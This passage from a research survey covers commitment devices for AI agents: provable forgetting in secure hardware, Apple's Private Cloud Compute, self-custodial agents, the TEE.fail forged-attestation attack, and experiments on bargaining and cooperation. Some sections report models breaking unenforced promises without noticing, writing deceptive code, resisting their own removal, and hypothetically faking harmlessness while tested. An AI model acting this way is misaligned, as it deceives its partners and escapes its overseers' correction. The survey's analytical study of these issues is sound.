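The machine's owner can also switch it off. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a user could escape a commitment built into an agent by shutting the agent down. Protected hardware is therefore better suited to promises not to do something than to promises to act.

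### Deals that depend on forgetting

A program in protected hardware might be able to prove that it has forgotten something, which people can't do. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study what an agent could gain from this ability. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder of the erasure, and they suggest that AI agents could get the same effect from trusted execution environments.

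Their first application addresses a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after inspecting it, the buyer already has it. Suppose half of all reports are worth 10 to the buyer and the rest are worthless. A buyer who can't inspect a report will pay at most 5 for it. If the owner of a good report can earn 7 by using it herself, she won't sell it for 5. Only worthless reports are left on the market, so the buyer won't pay anything.

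Showing the report first turns this into the trust game, because the seller relies on the buyer not to exploit her by taking its contents without paying. A buyer that provably forgets whatever it doesn't pay for can't do this. The seller can then let it read the report, and a good report sells for between 7 and 10. In Schlegel and Sun's version, the buyer pays a third party in advance and gets the money back only after forgetting. The seller may have to forget as well, because otherwise she could sell the same secret to someone else.

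They also apply the idea to war. Two generals could inspect each other's bases, negotiate based on what they saw, and then lose the memory of it. Losing the memory would protect the weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, where a country refuses inspectors because what they learned might help an attacker.

### A shop that forgets its customers

Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. Schlegel and Sun take this example from Wei Dai. A customer visits a shop on two days and wants one item each day. The item is worth the same to him both days, and every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. The shop doesn't know the value, but it can learn something from whether he buys on the first day, and he knows this.

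To find out what a shop with a memory will do, we can work backwards:

1. **The second price.** Suppose customers buy on the first day if the item is worth at least c to them, where c is $50 or more. After a sale, the shop knows that the value is between c and $100, and it does best to charge c. After a refusal, it knows that the value is below c, and it does best to charge half of c.
2. **The customer's choice.** A customer who values the item at exactly c gains c − p by buying at the first day's price p, and nothing on the second day. By waiting, he gains c/2. The two are equal when c = 2p, so at a price of $30 he buys only if the item is worth at least $60 to him.
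3. **The first price.** Measure money in hundreds of dollars. A share 1 − 2p of customers buys on both days and pays p + 2p. A further share p waits and then pays p. The shop's average income is 3p(1 − 2p) + p², or 3p − 5p², which is highest at p = 0.3.

The shop therefore charges $30 at first, and then $60 after a sale or $30 after a refusal. It earns $45 per customer on average.

If the shop provably forgets each customer overnight, buying on the first day can't raise the price on the second, so the customer buys whenever the item is worth more than the price. The shop's best price is $50 on both days, and it earns $50 on average.

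| Value to the customer | Pays a shop that remembers | Pays a shop that forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Below $30 | Nothing | Nothing |
| $30 to $50 | $30, on the second day | Nothing |
| $50 to $60 | $30, on the second day | $50 on each day |
| Above $60 | $30, then $60 | $50 on each day |

The shop earns more when it has less information. It would earn the same if it could promise to charge $50 on both days, but a customer who has just paid $50 has no reason to believe the price will stay there.

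Schlegel and Sun list this among the games in which forgetting makes the outcome more efficient, but the customers lose more than the shop gains. A customer who values the item at $70 gains $50 in total from a shop that remembers and $40 from one that forgets. Everyone who would have bought anything is worse off, because the shop no longer has to attract people with a low first price. The customers' average gain drops from $32.50 to $25. So a partner shouldn't assume that an agent's forgetting is meant to help them. In the sale of information, both sides gain because there would be no sale without forgetting.

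Forgetting can also make an agent a tougher negotiator. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller asks $10,000 and a buyer offers $4,000. Each pretends to be too stubborn to move, so they waste time waiting. If the buyer visibly gives up any memory of how long they have been haggling, he will keep making the same offer, so the seller gives in. This works when only one side can forget. If both could, both might hold out, like the two drivers who each throw out the steering wheel.

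### What provable forgetting requires

In Schlegel and Sun's model, the other players see the agent forget, the agent knows that it has done so, and it can't recover the memory later. A real system would have to meet several conditions to achieve this:

- The information enters only the protected area, since a copy anywhere else would survive.
- The code deletes the information whenever the deal calls for it, and the partner has checked this.
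- Nothing that leaves the protected area contains the information.

The last condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because it could repeat a secret in different words. Schlegel and Sun suggest having several instances of a model check each other's reasoning for leaks. This is a weaker safeguard than deletion, particularly if copies of one model can predict that the others won't report a leak. The decision itself also reveals information. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company that wants to buy a house, probably because it has found oil underneath.

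Small leaks add up if someone can run the program repeatedly. Suppose an agent's secret is the highest price it will pay, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023. The program reveals only whether the agent would accept a given price. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten runs are enough to find the exact figure.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced one-time programs in 2008. Such a program runs exactly once, and its secrets are then gone. Ordinary software can't do this, because anyone who has the file can copy it before running it. Schlegel and Sun say that practical versions need trusted execution environments. The hardware must also keep a record of the run that its owner can't reset.

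They give the example of someone on holiday who wants a friend to watch for urgent messages but not read everything else. A program with limited use of the account could read the mail, pass on anything urgent from the family and forget the rest.

Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which this kind of protection slowed language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. A partner could avoid trusting the hardware by demanding a cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly. But Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such proofs made networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times slower.

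### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built a service that makes much the same promise to its users. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, these servers can't keep a user's data after answering, and even staff with administrative access can't see it. The design removes the usual ways of getting at the data:

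- The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave them.
- Each server encrypts its storage with random keys that it never saves. After a restart, nobody can read what was there before.
- A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers. Someone who broke into one server couldn't choose whose requests to read.

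Outsiders can check much of this. Apple puts the fingerprint of every software version in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A phone sends data only to servers whose attested fingerprint is in the log. Researchers can examine the published software and run it in a simulated server. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

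Apple could still sign and log a software version that kept users' data, and phones would accept it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, so a harmful one might run for weeks before anyone outside could examine it. Apple could not do this without leaving permanent evidence, and the resulting penalty could be very large for a company that sells privacy. That penalty may deter Apple from keeping the data, but it doesn't make doing so impossible.

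Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, adds that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the servers solely to answer requests. If Apple also used the servers to train models on personal data, some of that data would remain in the models. Apple's description mentions only answering requests.

Apple has since moved some of the most demanding work to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same requirements but says this version would reach the full set of protections gradually, over a summer preview period, so early users were relying on less than the full guarantee.

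### Agents whose makers cannot reach their keys

Private Cloud Compute limits the company that runs the servers. Some developers use the same kind of hardware to lock themselves out of their own AI agents. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with its own Twitter account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its makers wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts.

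The agent's program received the passwords to an email account and a Twitter account. Inside the protected area, it replaced both passwords with new ones. It checked that the email account had no recovery option, removed any phone number and connected apps from the Twitter account, and ended all sessions. It then produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone could compare the fingerprint with the published code and conclude that only the program could post.

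Nous Research openly describes the gaps in this setup. The language model ran at an outside company, OpenRouter, which the makers trusted to return the model's real answers. After seven days, the program revealed the passwords to the makers so that they could recover the account. They could also unplug the machine at any time.

People want such agents mainly because they don't trust other people. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who had worked with agents on blockchains and similar systems. One said that people trust an agent with a cryptocurrency because no human holds the keys that would let them suddenly sell everything. Another pointed out that the models usually run on ordinary centralised platforms, so much of the agents' independence is only apparent.

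Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large Twitter following, shows how easily people believe in an unverified limit. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, and a cryptocurrency its fans launched was briefly worth $1 billion. Hu and colleagues write that supporters trusted such agents because there was no human operator to manipulate them. But according to Nous Research, Truth Terminal's operators posted its messages by hand, and its creator had its passwords and keys.

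A real limit of this kind can also be dangerous. Hu and colleagues warn that sealing an unreliable model off from the people who might correct it can make its mistakes more harmful, especially if the model has no off switch. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that hold their own keys on a blockchain and keep running after their owners die. In 2016, stopping a faulty blockchain program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the entire network.

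One developer told Hu and colleagues that his system lets a single keyholder, several keyholders together or a vote approve changes to an agent. This resembles the jointly held keys discussed earlier and seems a safer choice for an agent that might go wrong.

The same hardware can instead keep the keys away from the agent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a service that stores keys in a protected area, where an agent can only request signatures. A separate policy determines which requests to grant, so a company could, for example, refuse payments above a set amount. This is much closer to what the bank in the first section needs, because here the limit applies to the agent.

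Blockchain programs can also work exactly as written and still be exploited. The operators who put transactions in order can see them before they take effect. As Sun and colleagues explain, an operator can insert its own transaction just before or after someone else's to profit. Some of these systems only monitor participants and punish rule-breakers, which fails when the gain from cheating far exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from this kind of imbalance.

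### Binding an agent to its tools

An agent can gain abilities without any change to its program, for example by connecting to a new tool while it runs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that becomes invalid when this happens. The certificate names the agent's model and contains a fingerprint of all its tools, including their versions and permissions. Before giving the agent access to anything sensitive, a verifier computes the fingerprint of its current tools and refuses access if the fingerprint has changed. A programming assistant that acquires a web browser would lose its access until a person or organisation approved it again. New conversations and memories don't affect the certificate. An agent can delegate work to other agents, but it can't give them more authority than it has.

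The fingerprint covers the source code of a tool if that code is public, but only the public description of a closed tool, such as its name, version and request format. A supplier could therefore change what a closed tool does without affecting the certificate. The verifier also needs an accurate list of the tools the agent currently has.

A partner may also want to check that the agent is using the declared model. Where protected hardware is unavailable, Zhou proposes having a verifier rerun a random sample of past requests and compare the answers. If an agent deviates in a share ε of its interactions, it passes n checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 passes, the partner can be 95% confident that the share is below about 3%, and after 1,000 passes, below about 0.3%. These checks are useful against an agent that cheats regularly, but they offer little protection from one that behaves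 well until a single, very valuable deal. An honest agent may also sometimes appear to deviate, because models do not always repeat their own answers. Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in consistency among nine models.

In Zhou's tests with groups of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven attempted attacks without a false alarm and added less than 0.02% to the running time. Zhou chose the attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about the scheme than a period of real use would be.

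### Limits built into chips

Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, which would run only code with a proof of compliance, remain a proposal. Companies do use chips that enforce a simpler rule. Apple's servers, for instance, run only code that Apple has signed. Such a chip checks who approved a program, not whether the program is safe, so a partner can rely on it only as far as they trust the signer.

In 2021, Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected someone mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that lifted the restriction on one model, and miners later found ways around it on most others. A limit on dangerous AI work would be harder to enforce, because harmless and harmful models use the same arithmetic.

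### Attacks on protected hardware

The checks described so far depend on the chip's signature being genuine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. According to Schneier, someone with physical access to the machine can use it to defeat the latest protections from all three major chipmakers in minutes and at little cost. SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

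*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers forged an attestation with a meaningless fingerprint, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. An attacker could forge one the same way with the fingerprint of any program. A partner could then read that program's code, confirm that the fingerprint matched, and still be dealing with a different program.

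Intel says that physical attacks like the one in *TEE.fail* (2025) are outside what its protections cover, and AMD takes the same position. Schneier objects that this hardware should protect against physical access. Who is right depends on whom the partner fears. A hospital that rents computers from a large cloud company may worry mostly about criminals attacking over the internet, whom the hardware still helps to stop. But the partner of an AI agent often has to worry about the agent's developer, who may own the machine and can open it in private. Such a developer is deterred only by the cost of the attack, which is small.

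One remedy is to keep the machine with someone who has no interest in breaking the limit, much as Patell and Guest would place American chips in another country. Another is to avoid depending on a single manufacturer. Apple's service in Google's data centres uses Intel and Nvidia technology of the kind that TEE.fail affects, but Apple says it doesn't rely on this technology alone. It keeps a permanent, verifiable record of every machine in the service, so an attacker can't simply add one of its own. For parts that could leak users' data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger would have to defeat them all.

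Networks that let anyone contribute a machine can't use the first remedy and are more exposed. Flashbots, whose products depend heavily on the hardware now available, acknowledges in *Explore alternative TEE designs* that far better hardware is needed. It is working on an open design but expects this to take time.

### When isolation depends on the configuration

Many limits on AI agents rely on ordinary isolation, such as a test environment meant to have no connection to outside systems. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on imitation companies, but a mistake in the settings leaves the test environment connected to the internet. The agent might break into a real company while the developer believes it can't reach one.

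The developer in this example would be wrong about the surroundings rather than about the model's abilities. A more capable agent is more likely to find a gap in its surroundings that its developers overlooked.

Attestation doesn't correct a faulty configuration; the hardware will sign a genuine statement of the mistaken settings. A partner therefore has to examine the configuration as carefully as the code and check that the fingerprint covers both. TEE_HEE's fingerprint, for example, covered the virtual machine's software and its starting settings. If only a firewall on another machine had kept the agent from the rest of the internet, the attestation would have been the same whether or not the firewall was on.

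## Experiments on whether people and AI agents bind themselves

Game theory predicts when an agent should accept a limit, but people sometimes miscalculate or care about more than their own payoff, and AI systems may too. For example, experienced players in Huck and Müller's experiment came close to full commitment in a game where the most pessimistic theory predicts that commitment is worthless.

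### People who could commit before bargaining

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave 288 students in Jena, Germany, the chance to bind themselves with real money at stake. Each pair of students had to divide 12 euros. A proposer offered the responder a share, and the responder set the lowest share they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

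In the basic version, the proposer didn't know the responder's minimum. In another, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last, both could commit at the same time. Players could avoid committing by choosing zero, but they couldn't take a commitment back. Each participant played one version for 16 rounds, with a new partner each round.

People who care only about money should behave very differently in these versions. Without commitments, a responder should accept any offer, so the proposer should keep everything. A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer with 2, which is what the proposer would get anyway. This puts the responder in the position of Schelling's house buyer.

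The responders used this power with restraint. Their average commitment was about 6.4 euros, and none of them demanded 10. Proposers in the basic version had the same advantage and used it more aggressively. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, 39 times in all.

By the last round, the power to commit was worth about 2.3 euros to a responder, and Chlaß and Miettinen detected no loss to proposers. Responders could gain without proposers losing because fewer negotiations failed. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the basic version when only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. The theory had predicted that no negotiations would fail in any version, and that responders with the power to commit would earn far more than proposers. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders did earn more than proposers when only responders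 could commit, but their detailed results show the two sides earning about the same.

When both sides could commit, a proposer had nothing to gain by committing, because a proposer who waited could match the offer to the responder's minimum. Most proposers committed anyway, and by the end almost everyone on both sides had chosen 5 or 6 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen think participants were returning each other's restraint and wanted both sides to have similar opportunities. A dislike of unequal payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because it should have restrained proposers just as much in the basic version.

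The experiment shows that people will voluntarily bind themselves and that others take these commitments seriously. But the responders bound themselves in order to bargain, giving up the ability to accept a low offer rather than the ability to harm their partner. Trust played little part because the computer enforced every commitment.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models keep their word when breaking it carries no penalty. They used nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games for three to five players. They assigned each model a public announcement of what it would do, told it what the others had announced, and then asked for its actual choice.

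In one of the games, three players start with 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all three promise to contribute everything and keep their word, each gets 7.5. If one player breaks its promise and contributes nothing, it gets 10 and the other two get 5 each.

The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, with rates from 29% for the small model Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these broken promises hurt no one. Shi and colleagues tested every possible combination of announcements, so some models had promised to do something foolish, such as going to a bar that would then be overcrowded. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would harm the group. The second figure is probably the better guide to how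 often a model would exploit a partner in the trust game.

Shi and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the models tested, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking its word. A partner that looked for signs of betrayal in an agent's stated reasoning might therefore find none.

The models were prompted to maximise their payout, and their promises were assigned to them. Shi and colleagues expect that a model that breaks an assigned promise would also break one of its own. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, and a model might treat a promise it never made as just another fact about the game. The results are still consistent with those of the trust game, where a promise alone changes little.

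### Agents that learn to offer binding proposals

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave agents a way to make their promises binding. These agents were not language models. They were much simpler programs that learned by trial and error to increase their own reward. Each round had three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
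2. Each agent sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole plan.
3. If everyone accepts, the game carries out the plan. If anyone rejects it, all the agents choose freely.

The agents therefore chose their own limits, which were binding. But a limit took effect only if everyone agreed, and usually lasted a single move.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Agents that are free to choose soon learn to defect, so rejecting a plan leads to −2 for each. An agent therefore does better by accepting mutual cooperation (−1) and rejecting any plan in which only the other agent defects (−3). If an agent proposes to defect while its partner proposes to cooperate, the partner will reject the plan and both will get −2. The agent can get −1 by proposing to cooperate, so it learns to do that.

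The learning method helps with this last step because each agent takes into account how its proposal affects the others' decisions to accept. The agents ended up proposing and accepting mutual cooperation almost every time, and they still defected whenever a plan fell through. Agents that learned independently with no way to commit settled on mutual defection within a few rounds of training, as did agents that could offer each other payments under a contract. Agents with a mediator that recommended actions to raise the total payoff did better than these two groups, but not as well as agents that made binding proposals.

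In another game, one player can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. No single move benefits both players, so agents that could commit to only one move had nothing to agree on. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several moves at once, the agents learned to take turns, which earns each of them half a point per round on average. In a game about contributing to a common pool, agents in groups of up to ten accepted each other's plans more than 99% of the time.

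The agents hadn't become trustworthy in general. They also learned to accept plans in which they would defect while their partner cooperated, so a careless partner could still lose. In the common-pool game, and in some versions of the others, the designers also helped the agents during training by penalising proposals that would leave any player worse off than with no deal. The game enforced every agreement, so no agent had to check whether another was bound.

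### Language models that write their strategies as code

When programs play on behalf of agents, the partner can read the commitment in the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

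In the trust game, a check can support commitment even if it is wrong up to a third of the time, so an error rate of 12% might be good enough. But the people who wrote these strategies weren't trying to mislead a reader. Models also did worse on programs that make random choices, and an agent could write such a program to hide its intentions.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program received the other's code and then played ten rounds of the game. Each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing. An agent had to submit a program but could choose what was in it, and the program bound the agent only for those ten rounds.

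Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff. They told others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. They also had the agents play a game about collecting coins on a grid, where a player gets a point for each coin it takes, but loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of its colour. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs:

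| Instruction | What the programs mostly did |
|---|---|
| Maximise payoff without deception | Defended against the opponent's tricks, and sometimes copied its logic |
| Maximise payoff | Mixed exploitation with defence |
| Maximise payoff, using deception | Tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and sometimes included code meant to mislead |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compare what these agents earned, but not how often they cooperated. Agents of every type generally earned the most against agents told not to deceive. Those agents lost a moderate amount to exploitation, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In the coin game, one deceptive agent simply wrote a program that predicted the opponent's reply to each possible move and picked the move with the best result.

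The programs read each other's code most in the first of the ten matches. After that they relied much more on how the opponent had behaved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. A program that plays ten rounds can punish a defection without reading any code, so ordinary reciprocity may explain more of the cooperation than conditional commitment does. A one-round game would better test whether language models can reach the cooperation that program equilibrium theory allows. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment by Hutter (2020), in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to reach that cooperation.

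They also calculated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents could last, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that only maximised their payoff took over whatever the starting mix. Non-deceptive agents may have done better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit for tat is easy to program and appears often in the text that models learn from.

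Reading code is simpler when both players want the same result. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write programs in response to a partner's code in such games. The programs quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple games, but the results were unstable in a harder one about collecting food. Neither player could gain by defecting, so these games tested coordination and didn't require trust.

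### Rules that agents write and vote on

Agents can also bind themselves as a group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) put five language-model agents in charge of a shared fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 fish per round and is permanently out if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings.

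After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and can propose laws in the form of short programs. Software tests each proposed law on a copy of the game and shows the voters what the law would do. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and runs again in every later round. The agents choose their own limits as a group, but an agent that votes against a law still has to obey it if it passes.

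When the lake could feed everyone, groups with laws got through all 12 rounds without starvation in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups without laws. The difference is encouraging but could be chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When fish were barely sufficient, only 2 runs in 40 succeeded, with or without laws. When the lake could eventually feed only four agents, 1 run succeeded with laws and none without.

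The agents were much more willing to limit their catches than to remove a member:

| Type of law | Share of all proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Support for poorer members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal of a member the ballot names | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would happen only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

A legal catch limit avoids the main difficulty of giving something up in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it can restrain everyone at once. An agent that fishes less on its own leaves more for the others to take. An agent that is removed loses everything, and the agents strongly resisted removal when they could see which of them would be removed.

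Rehm tested this by putting different versions of a law from an earlier run to a new vote. Only 8% of voters approved the law when it would remove a named agent immediately, but 55% approved when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the ballot didn't name the agent. In that second version, voters who would be removed themselves approved about as often as voters who wouldn't. When an added line named the agent to be removed later, approval was 37 percentage points lower among voters who saw their own name than among those who saw another agent's.

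Voters still favored the later removal over the immediate one when they saw the law's full source code instead of a summary, though approval fell to 35% for the later removal and 4% for the immediate one. They generally understood the code, since 80% of those voting on the later removal mentioned it in their explanations. So an agent may agree to a limit it fully understands mainly because the limit doesn't affect it yet. It could then have a strong reason to look for a way out once the limit does affect it.

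### Longer memory and less cooperation

Agents could also give up memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see, from none to 80. They tested seven models in four games that lasted up to 500 rounds, with copies of the same model playing each other. The researchers imposed the limit, and in the main experiment it was the same for all players.

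In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the players cooperated at least 95% of the time regardless of how long their memory was. In the other 18, cooperation was typically highest when players could see five rounds or fewer, and longer memory reduced it, sometimes drastically. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two rounds, but only 21% of the time when it could see 80. In a trust game, Google's Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51% to under 10%, and its average reward dropped from 8.59 to 5.19. Having no memory was usually bad too, because a player that can't see what its opponent did can't reward cooperation.

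The contents of the memory mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. With a long memory, a single defection stays in view for many rounds and can keep provoking retaliation. People may have a similar problem. Very long memories made human players less cooperative in an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021), which Liu and colleagues cite.

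Shorter memory helped in these experiments because the models played better, not because others knew what they had forgotten, so the results don't show that an agent can gain by provably forgetting. A player that reasoned well could have ignored old grievances without forgetting them. Liu and colleagues gave one model, Mistral-7B, extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning. With 80 rounds in memory, it then cooperated between 15 and 79 percentage points more often, depending on the game. A short memory may therefore help today's weaker models but be unnecessary for better ones.

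### What agents playing for points can show

The students in Jena took home between 5 and 14 euros, whereas a language model in one of these games has only an instruction to care about points and keeps nothing when the game ends. Its choices can depend heavily on how the instruction describes its role. In another of Rehm's tests, agents voted on a law that would remove them from a fishery too small to feed everyone. With no added comment, 34% voted for their own removal, compared with 91% after a sentence about their duty to the community and 2.5% after a sentence about acting in their own interest.

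Such experiments can still show what models are able to do. A model that can't tell from a program's code whether the program will cooperate won't be able to rely on that code outside the laboratory either. The experiments are also fairly good evidence about agents that work for clients, because those agents get their goals from instructions too. If a company tells its purchasing agent to get the lowest price, the agent may well break promises as readily as the models told to maximise their payout.

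These experiments are much weaker evidence about a system with lasting goals of its own. Such a system might value an ability for uses that no prompt mentions. If it knew people were testing it, it might also give up the ability in a game to seem harmless, then refuse when the loss would be real. The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained are somewhat closer to this case, because rewards shaped their behaviour directly and no prompt told them what goals to pursue. But they exist only within very simple games, so they have no other use for the options they give up.

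### The missing experiment

No AI agent in these experiments could visibly and permanently remove one of its own options. The trained agents were free again after each agreement, and the agents that wrote programs could replace those programs after ten rounds. The experiments also did not measure whether partners reward an agent after verifying that it cannot take a certain action.

The trust game would be a simple way to fill this gap. Before the partner decides whether to rely on the agent, the agent could delete the option to exploit. The software running the game would then refuse that action for the rest of the experiment, including in side games where the same action has a harmless and profitable use. Comparing several conditions would show what the partner is responding to:

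| Condition | What the partner knows | Prediction for players who care only about payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't delete anything | The agent can exploit | The partner declines |
| The agent can only claim to have deleted the option | The claim | The partner declines |
| The agent can delete the option in secret | Nothing about the deletion | The agent keeps the option |
| The agent can delete the option in public | Whether the option is gone | The agent deletes it if the deals are worth more, and the partner relies on it |
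| The experimenter deletes the option | The option is gone | The partner relies on the agent |

If partners relied on agents more when the agents chose to make the deletion than when the experimenter made it, they would be rewarding the choice to delete as well as the resulting inability.

The experimenter could also vary how much the deleted option is worth in the side games. With three deals at stake, a public deletion gains the agent 6 points, so the agent should delete an option worth 4 points in the side games and keep one worth 8. An agent that deleted both equally often would probably be responding to the wording of the task. The experimenter could check this by giving the actions neutral names and changing the instructions.

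Another version could offer the agent a fake deletion that sometimes passes inspection. With a single deal and an option worth 1 point elsewhere, the agent should choose the real deletion if a fake would pass 10% of the time, and the fake if it would pass half the time. Running the same tests both on agents trained to earn the payoffs and on models that only read about them in a prompt would show how much the results depend on what the agent has at stake.
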